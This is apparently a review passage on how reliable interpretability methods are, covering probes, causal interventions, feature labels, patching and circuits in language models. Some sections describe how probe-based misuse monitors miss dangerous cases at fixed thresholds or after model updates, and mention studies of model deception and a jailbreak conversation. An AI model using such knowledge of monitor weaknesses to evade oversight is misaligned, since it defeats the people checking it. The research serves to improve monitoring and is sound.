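These drops don't show exactly what the model lost. The navigation problems have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but Chameleon-7B scored about 14% after the deletion at layer 5. A model that had only lost track of its position should do better, so the deletion probably also disrupted how it answered these questions.

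### When the intervention is at fault

If changing a decoded direction has no effect, the model may not use the information, or the intervention may have failed to change it. If there is an effect, it may come from damage to other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures both problems. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective but not complete, so the paper combines the two scores in a way that heavily penalises a low value on either.

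Deleting a probe's direction can easily fail to remove the information the probe decodes. Jiang deleted a probe's direction from the activations of small sequence models, then trained a new probe on the edited activations. In every case checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one.

One of the models, a pretrained version of Mamba, had learned to track whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even. Deleting a single direction lowered its accuracy by just 0.02%, but when Jiang kept deleting directions until linear probes failed, the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Deleting equally many random directions did little harm. These results are strong evidence against concluding from the single deletion that the information is unused, but weaker evidence that the model needs parity itself, because repeated deletion can also remove information correlated with parity.

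An intervention can also target the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, a larger version of the model above, Zhang and colleagues first deleted a direction they had estimated without real images, and found no effect in any of 19 settings. They then re-estimated the direction from real images processed in the model's normal way. Deleting this new direction in the middle layers lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% but barely changed accuracy on the logic problems.

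The opposite error is an intervention that changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose one unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while a second unit affects the output but is always 0. If the first unit is 0 in one run and 2 in another, copying the activation along the diagonal between the two units from the second run into the first adds 1 to each unit. The output changes because the second unit is now 1, a value it never takes in normal use.

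*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where swapping one such direction reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8%. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The effects show that the direction can influence the model's answer, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes.

### A steering test that failed its own check

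Some researchers train probes to predict a model's final answer from the activations during its written reasoning, and take success as a sign that the model has already decided. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested another explanation, that the probe detects the word the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, while another predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

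The result was different for another model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions. Probes decoded the final answer at 63 points above the baseline, compared with 23 points for the next option. The task and the type of probe also changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

To test whether the decoded information controls what Qwen3.5-4B writes, Han and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for another candidate. A check they set in advance required this push to change at least some final answers when applied at the point where the model writes them, but it changed none of 400. The edit did affect the network, since it changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. Because the check failed, they declared the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

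This was the right decision. The model was about to write its answer, so information about that answer had to be somewhere in the network. If a method can't change the answer even at that point, its failure to change the answer elsewhere doesn't show that the information there is unused.

In an exploratory follow-up, they took all the activations at one layer just before the model named a candidate and replaced them with those from just before it named a different one. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Han and colleagues note that this is roughly what anyone would expect, because the activations just before a word must contain what the model needs to write it.

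The same objection applies to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), in which language models answered yes-or-no questions about made-up worlds where, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe found the answer that fitted the made-up world about 97% of the time, but the models gave it only about half the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activations along one direction had no detectable effect. Copying the whole state of a late layer from a matched question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, but that state may have contained the word the model was about to write.

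A test can also be unable to detect a change in one direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model in which a probe decoded the truth perfectly, but weak steering did not change how often the model told the truth. In one version of the experiment, that rate was already 0% before steering, so the test could have detected an increase but not a decrease.

### What a probe can do without a causal claim

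A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. Companies now use probes to detect misuse, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since they reuse activations the model computes anyway. A probe that flags dangerous requests works if its scores are reliably higher for dangerous requests than for harmless ones. Even a probe that only recognises vocabulary could do this, until people phrase the same requests differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complemented other classifiers well for detecting cyber misuse, but that changes in the kind of input remained a difficult problem.

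Monitoring also requires a threshold for raising an alarm, but AUROC, the usual measure of probe quality, doesn't depend on one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 dangerous cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%. The test had slightly fewer dangerous cases than the researchers had required in advance, so they treat this result as inconclusive.

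A threshold can also stop working when a developer updates the model. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless requests set off the alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary updates changed the false-alarm rate but had little effect on AUROC, which measures ranking. Checking the ranking therefore missed most of the harmful updates, while estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

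## Why a feature's label may not describe what the feature does

A researcher who trains a probe picks a concept first and then looks for it in the activations. Training a sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of unnamed features, which a person or a language model labels afterwards. The usual labelling procedure never tests whether a feature labelled "honesty" makes the model honest, but short labels like this one or "gender bias awareness" are easy to read as descriptions of what the features do.

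### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical automated procedure for labeling features. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave a second language model 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write a label describing the pattern. They then tested the labels in several ways. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it uses the label to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a passage. In simulation, an older test, a model uses the label to predict how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

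All of these steps concern what switches the feature on. A sparse autoencoder stores that separately from what the feature adds:

aᵢ = σ(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

contribution of feature i = aᵢdᵢ

Here x is the model's activations, eᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers that determine when the feature is active, σ is a function that typically turns low values into zero, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The label describes inputs that make aᵢ large. The feature's effect on the output depends on dᵢ and on how later layers respond to it, but the procedure doesn't examine either one.

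More activation data would not necessarily show what a feature does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that two response functions can fit the same observations and still respond differently to an intervention. If a layer stores the same fact twice, as in the earlier probe example, its activations can't show which copy the model uses.

A label can also mislead about what activates the feature. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying by language models, reports that obvious examples of strategic deception failed to activate features labeled as related to deception. One possible reason is that these features respond only to text about deception, not to text in which somebody deceives.

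### Early tests of labels

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons (single units in a network's layers) of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the labels with the highest simulation scores. On average, 64% of the test examples that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

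Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score so well. The simulation score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds to "2000" but not "2001", the label "years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong. But a random passage will almost never contain "2001", so the error is unlikely to lower the score.

They also tested whether changing the labeled neurons changed the model's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, changing the neurons with the relevant labels worked about as well as changing random ones, though changing number-related neurons worked somewhat better than changing random ones.

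Activations were still useful for finding neurons that mattered. When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by how well their activations picked out the relevant words, the swaps worked much better than they did with the labelled neurons or the random ones. The written labels had lost information that the activations contained. Single neurons may also have been the wrong thing to label, since no task depended on just one of them. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to find better units.

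Even with better units, a label may not describe what a feature does. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested 29 features of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet by adding each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge stayed mostly intact between −5 and 5. Within that range, turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate in texts about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

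Some features did what their labels suggested. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced most kinds of bias. But Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect to match the contexts that activate it. It also noted that its labels capture topics and don't necessarily indicate direction. The label "Gender bias awareness" describes a topic, although it sounds like a disposition.

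### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed

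output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/|V|) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If steering raises a listed token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in an early layer activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

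In a sample of 6,800 features from two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, most scored near zero on at least one measure. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

Part of this separation follows from how Arad and colleagues define the scores. A feature gets both high scores only if it activates on certain words and then promotes words from the same list. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a useful feature would rarely do this. The few features with two high scores often promoted a word that commonly follows the activating one, such as "lenses" after "contact". A feature with a low input score may still have a good activation label. For example, the hair feature might activate reliably on phrases that usually come before "hair".

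For steering, Arad and colleagues counted how often the generated texts contained words from a feature's list. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score already measures whether steering promotes words from the list. They also used AxBench, an independent benchmark in which a language model rates whether a text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions:

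| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench's developers reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues' own run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, which is roughly right compared with the earlier results. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selecting features by output score therefore helps, but much of the reported gain at layer 31 came from other differences between the two studies. Asking the model for the concept worked about twice as well as the best steering.

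### One feature at five strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how much the result can depend on that strength. They labelled a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, while adding the feature's direction at five strengths. For scale, the model's activations at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

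| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Suppressing the feature at −1000 almost eliminated disclaimers, so a researcher who tried only that would think the label was right. But disclaimers also became less common at +1000, which on its own would suggest that the feature prevents them. The unsteered rate of 87.5% left little room for a rise, but the label gives no reason to expect a fall when the feature is turned up.

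At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, telling one user it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the disclaimer and this voice are two forms of the same direction at different strengths. But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

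They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, with a feature whose label also mentioned self-disclaimers. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The label gave readers reason to expect fewer disclaimers, but not the change of voice. Most answers still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice must often have appeared alongside it instead of replacing it.

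These labels came from the models' answers to the researchers' own prompts. The standard procedure uses a broad collection of texts, which might have revealed the second voice. The study also doesn't show how common such changes are. A search through 50 features of the Qwen model found no further convincing case, but the strengths that changed the model's style usually damaged the text too.

### Changed behaviour or broken text

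Steering can make a behaviour disappear by making the model incoherent. Another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", seemed to reverse its effect at +1000. Only 1.4% of answers at that setting contained philosophical vocabulary, but 88.9% were repeated words or nonsense. Strong steering can also lead to the opposite mistake. Paulo and colleagues note that a strong enough intervention can make the model give the same output whatever the prompt, and that such an effect is trivial to describe.

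Standard checks can miss this kind of damage. They flag very short outputs, a word repeated many times in a row, or long runs of one character, but not a sentence repeated with small changes. At +500, the check in the table flagged none of the disclaimer feature's answers, although they had less than half the normal variety of words. Another common check measures how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that repetitive text scores better on this check than text with a real change of style, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

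Steering features one at a time can also hide what they do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at −500, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes. A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs.

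To test whether any push of this size would have the same effect, they pushed the activations in 50 random directions, distorting them by about as much. Codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs. They also suppressed five other sets of three features, and none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, although the standard check flagged more of these outputs as broken. So the unusual kind of damage depended on which features they suppressed.

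They conclude that the three features are "individually substitutable but jointly necessary" for writing with concrete content. The evidence for joint necessity is weaker than the evidence against random damage. Three nearly perpendicular pushes of 500 add up to one of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single feature at −1000. That single push produced codes in 1 of 90 outputs, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features together, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features broke 5 of 24 outputs, suppressing one feature by an equal amount broke 3 of 24, and random directions broke none of 120. On that model, the size of the push may explain most of the difference between one feature and three.

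Steering along random directions also damages a model's output. On Qwen, it reduced the variety of words by about a third. A researcher who compares the model steered with a feature only to the unsteered model could easily attribute this general damage to the feature.

### Whether the effect is the same in every context

Even at a fixed strength, a feature may do different things in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context c, they computed

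Δ(c) = scores without the feature − scores with it

where the scores are the numbers that the model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. They then compared the directions of these changes, using the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. This measure is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction. If two contexts agree perfectly and a third is perpendicular to both, it is 1/3.

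The study covered two groups of features from three kinds of sparse autoencoder. Features in the first group were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of 239 had a single consistent effect. Features in the second group help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had a single consistent effect, and between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, showed some simpler structure, usually a few directions instead of one.

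In one task, removing nine features from the first group together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues explain that copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to raise the scores of different words, so a feature can do the same job each time without promoting the same words.

A real honesty feature might raise the score of "yes" after one question and "no" after another, so its effects would look inconsistent in this test even if its label were right. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a feature promotes a fixed set of words than against labels that describe a function. It also comes from one layer of one small model, and most features in both groups either had too little data or fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

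The choice of contexts also matters for steering tests. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures each feature's effects on a mix of passages where the feature is most active, random passages, and passages where it is barely active or inactive. Effects measured on the last group may never occur in normal use.

### Labels based on effects

One proposed fix is to base a feature's label on how the feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, much as Arad and colleagues did to get their word lists. TokenChange turns the feature up on 32 random passages and averages the change in each token's score. In both cases, a language model then writes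 a label based on the most affected tokens.

The researchers tested each label by steering the model with the labeled feature and, separately, with two random features. They then asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the language model picked the right set 49% of the time with labels from activating texts, 57% with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels. So labels from activating texts carry some information about a feature's effects, and the two effect-based kinds carry moderately more. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best, at about 66%.

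Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activation labels and the VocabProj labels of 100 features. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the activation label, and in the remaining 23%, the two described different parts of what the feature does. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so either label alone would be misleading. The comparison covered only labels that had passed tests of both activation and effect, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

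Effect-based labels are worse than activation labels at predicting when a feature will activate. In a test on neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary activation labels passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Activation labels are therefore more useful for choosing a feature to detect a topic. VocabProj does not account for what later layers do to the feature's direction, and its labels predict effects less well for features in early layers. VocabProj and TokenChange both describe effects through individual tokens, so they may fail for features that track something hard to put into words, such as a position in the text.

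These labels can also lose the direction of the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the labelling model both the tokens that a feature promotes most and those it suppresses most, and for simplicity did not distinguish promoted from suppressed concepts. A feature labelled "honesty" could then make honest answers less likely, and an importance score without a sign is ambiguous in the same way.

A label based on a feature's effects is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) collected 112 "deception features" from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers prompted a model that held a secret key and classed its answer as deceptive unless it revealed the key. They counted a feature as a deception feature if steering it flipped this classification. A feature would therefore qualify if steering it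 merely garbled the answer, because garbled text doesn't reveal the key.

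## What patching and attribution graphs establish about mechanisms

Because patching intervenes inside the network, it comes closer to measuring a cause than most of the scores in the previous sections. But as the earlier refusal example showed, a patching result covers only the change and the prompts the researchers tried. To call a component the mechanism behind a behaviour, they need further assumptions about the rest of the network.

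### Activation patching and its approximation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with prompts about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the saved one, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If m measures the output, for example as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", the effect of replacing activation a with a′ is

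effect = m(a′) − m(a)

Patching a component can change the output only if its activation differs between the two prompts. Both prompts ask where a landmark is, so a component that recognises this kind of request has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it barely changes the output, even if the model can't answer without it.

Each patch needs its own run of the model, which is slow when there are thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

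effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between a and a′, so it can be far too small where the curve has flattened, as in the earlier example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x).

### When either of two paths is enough

Even an exact patching result can mislead if the network has a backup path. Suppose the output is f = A + B − AB, where A and B are two paths that each equal 1 when they carry the right answer and 0 when they don't. The output is 1 if at least one path carries the answer. Both paths are 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one.

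| Edit | Either path is enough: f = A + B − AB | Both paths are needed: f = AB |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Corrupt both in the clean run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Restore both in the corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

When either path is enough, ablating A has no effect, while patching a clean A into the corrupted run has the full effect. A researcher who concludes from the ablation that the model doesn't use A, or from the patch that the model needs A, assumes that nothing else can replace A. When both paths are needed, ablating A has the full effect and patching it has none.

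Attribution patching gives the same two results. The slope of f with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. The estimates are exactly right here and still don't reveal the second path. Corrupting both paths together does reveal it, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (units that move information between words) and therefore 10,296 pairs of heads.

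Real backup paths often compensate only partly for an ablated component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of it.

### Testing the edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines many first-order estimates. Its nodes are active sparse autoencoder features and possible output words, and each edge has a weight that estimates how much one node contributed to another. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built such graphs for conversations with the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's average activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model), so a feature needs only one node per turn instead of one per token. The weight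 of the edge from feature A to feature B is

W = α × (average of d·g over the tokens in A's turn)

Here α is A's activation, d is A's direction, and g is the gradient of B's pre-activation with respect to the model's activations at each token. The pre-activation is the number that determines whether B becomes active. If A's activation is 4 and the average slope is −0.5, the weight is −2, so A is estimated to lower B's pre-activation.

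To test the weights, Der and colleagues pushed the model's activations by one unit along A's direction at every token in A's turn and recorded the change in B's pre-activation. They did this for 40 edges in each of 300 conversations, with three kinds of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions. On average, the weight and the observed change had the same sign about 100% of the time. The lowest match for any graph was 95%, or two wrong signs out of 40.

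This is good evidence that the strongest edges have the right sign. But the sign of a turn-averaged weight comes entirely from the slope, and a push of one unit mostly checks that the slope holds over a short distance. A claim that B was active because A was active depends on what would happen if A were removed altogether, which is a larger change than a one-unit push.

The sizes of the weights agreed less closely with the observed changes, especially in longer conversations. Der and colleagues attribute the decline to effects that a linear estimate leaves out. But the design would produce some disagreement even in a perfectly linear model, because a turn-averaged weight multiplies the slope by A's activation, while the test pushed every feature by the same amount.

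The 40 edges were also the strongest ones between layers. One graph, for a 14-turn conversation, had 10.4 million edges, and about 110,000 remained after pruning. Weights close to zero are more likely to have the wrong sign, and an explanation that follows a long chain of edges may depend on some of these weak edges. Der and colleagues call the tested edges the "highest-weighted". If that means the largest positive weights, we learn little from the test about edges by which one feature suppresses another.

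The test also measured effects only on the next feature, not on the final answer. A may raise B's pre-activation by too little to make B active, and if B lowers the probability of the final answer, A's positive edge to B tends to lower it too.

In the 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. Der and colleagues worked back from the nonsense and picked out a chain of features with labels about repetitive text, jailbreak prompts, nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. These labels have the limits described in the previous section. The same search in a graph built from ordinary per-token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which they rejected because they saw no coherent causal relationship to the output.

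Yet the per-token graphs did as well on the sign test as the turn-averaged ones, and by one measure their weights matched the effect sizes best. So the edge tests can't show which of the two explanations is right. The turn-averaged chain makes more sense to a reader, but showing that it caused the nonsense would take another experiment, such as removing the jailbreak feature to see whether the repetition stops.

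They also gave the model a system prompt with 12 instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one instruction. In all eight cases, the relevant instruction received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features. For example, the instruction to show each step of a calculation received 7.0% when they asked for 347 × 28, up from 6.2% for the neutral question. The consistency is encouraging, but deleting the instruction and asking again would show more directly whether the answer depended on it.

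### Testing every connection in a model of a fly's visual system

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compares attribution scores with an intervention on every connection in a network. This was feasible because the network, a simulation of the fruit fly's visual system called flyvis, has only 604 connections. Each connection is a single strength shared by all the contacts from one type of cell to another. The developers of flyvis trained 50 versions with the same wiring to detect motion. Dhawan compared the two methods on ten of them, using two behaviours that involve the direction in which striped patterns seem to move.

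For each connection, Dhawan replaced the signal with zero, with its average over other movies, or with the signal from the movie for the other behaviour. The choice of replacement matters because a connection may carry a large signal that hardly varies. If the signal varies between 4 and 6, replacing it with zero removes all of it, while replacing it with its average, 5, removes only the variation.

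The table shows the results for first-order attribution patching, averaged over the models and both behaviours. The rank correlation covers all 604 connections. AUROC, the measure from the section on probes, here shows how well attribution patching ranks the 20 connections with the largest true effects above the others.

| Replacement the score was built for | Replacement in the experiment | Rank correlation | AUROC | True top 20 in the score's top 20 |
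|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.927 | 10 |
| Zero | Average over other movies | 0.13 | 0.933 | 10 |
| Average over other movies | Average over other movies | 0.87 | 0.970 | 13 |
| Zero | Signal from the other movie | 0.12 | 0.943 | 10 |
| Signal from the other movie | Signal from the other movie | 0.79 | 0.961 | 11 |

Dhawan concludes that the scores rank important connections highly under any of these reference values, but that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the score was built for. This is right about the shortlist of important connections, but their order is less reliable than "rank highly" might suggest. Among connections in the true top 100 for at least one comparison, the rank correlation was 0.13 with a mismatched reference value and 0.78 with a matched one. Even a matched score missed about a third of the true top 20.

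When the replacement was the average over other movies, between 43% and 46% of the connections with the largest true effects were inhibitory, meaning they lower the activity of the cell that receives them, compared with 37.7% of all connections. Assuming that every important connection excites its target would therefore be wrong for nearly half of them.

However, an inhibitory connection can strengthen the behaviour. Suppose cell A inhibits cell B, whose activity is 5 − 2A, and the network's response is 10 − 3B. Then the response is −5 + 6A, so raising A's activity strengthens the response by reducing B's activity, which weakens it. To find the direction of a connection's effect on the behaviour, a researcher has to alter the connection and check the sign of the resulting change in the behaviour.

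### Whether the important parts are enough

The connections with the largest individual effects may not produce the behaviour by themselves. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network still behaved like the full model on at least six of eight test movies. Reaching that threshold required a median of 320 of the 604 connections when they were ranked by their true individual effects, and a median of all 604 when they were ranked by the first-order scores.

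The result changed when Dhawan filled in the missing connections with their average signals from the same movie. A search then found sets that passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained any path from the cells that detect light to the part of the network that reports motion. The average signals had supplied information about the movie, so the small sets only appeared sufficient.

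Researchers face the same problem when they look for circuits in language models. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, S-Inhibition Heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

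To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that used three different names. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" kept 87% of its usual strength, so the circuit's 26 heads are nearly sufficient, but only with the network's MLP layers intact. These layers, which the test left unchanged, process each word's activations separately. The model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

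Necessity was harder to establish, because knocking out all the Name Mover Heads reduced the preference by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and Wang and colleagues added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. This is a real case of the two-path example. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test for missing parts, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared how the two then performed. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should perform about equally. Performance was similar when they removed random sets of heads or one whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the gap was 87% of the model's original preference, so the circuit is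 incomplete.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, matched the full model's performance more closely than the 26-head circuit did. The full model's preference for the right answer measured 3.56. The simpler circuit differed from that by 0.1, and the 26-head circuit by 0.46. A researcher using only this measure would choose the simpler circuit, although the stricter test more easily showed that it was incomplete.

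A head can be part of the circuit without promoting the answer. The S-Inhibition Heads help the model choose "Mary" by suppressing attention to "John". The Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss on mistakes by making it less confident.

The best evidence for the proposed mechanism may come from a prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted another mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They note that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result still supports the role of repetition.

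According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A network with backup paths may fail the ablation test even if the researcher has correctly described the path it normally uses, as the Name Mover Heads illustrate.

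A circuit can also outperform the model that contains it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies heads that let a model infer a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the intact model's margin in favour of the right label. With 189 heads, its margin on one kind of label was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. Those heads are more than sufficient, but they can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because some of the omitted components must normally reduce the margin.

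Circuits can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find circuits for GPT-2's name task on several kinds of sentence, keeping 5% of the connections. When tested on plain two-person sentences, the circuit found on those sentences had a faithfulness score of 0.07, while a circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33. So a search on a set of prompts may not find the best circuit for those prompts, even among circuits of the same size.

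### Patching through a path the model does not normally use

Researchers often patch a single direction within a layer instead of the whole layer. As the section on probes explained, such a patch can change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda report the example given there, in which patching one direction during GPT-2's name task had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer.

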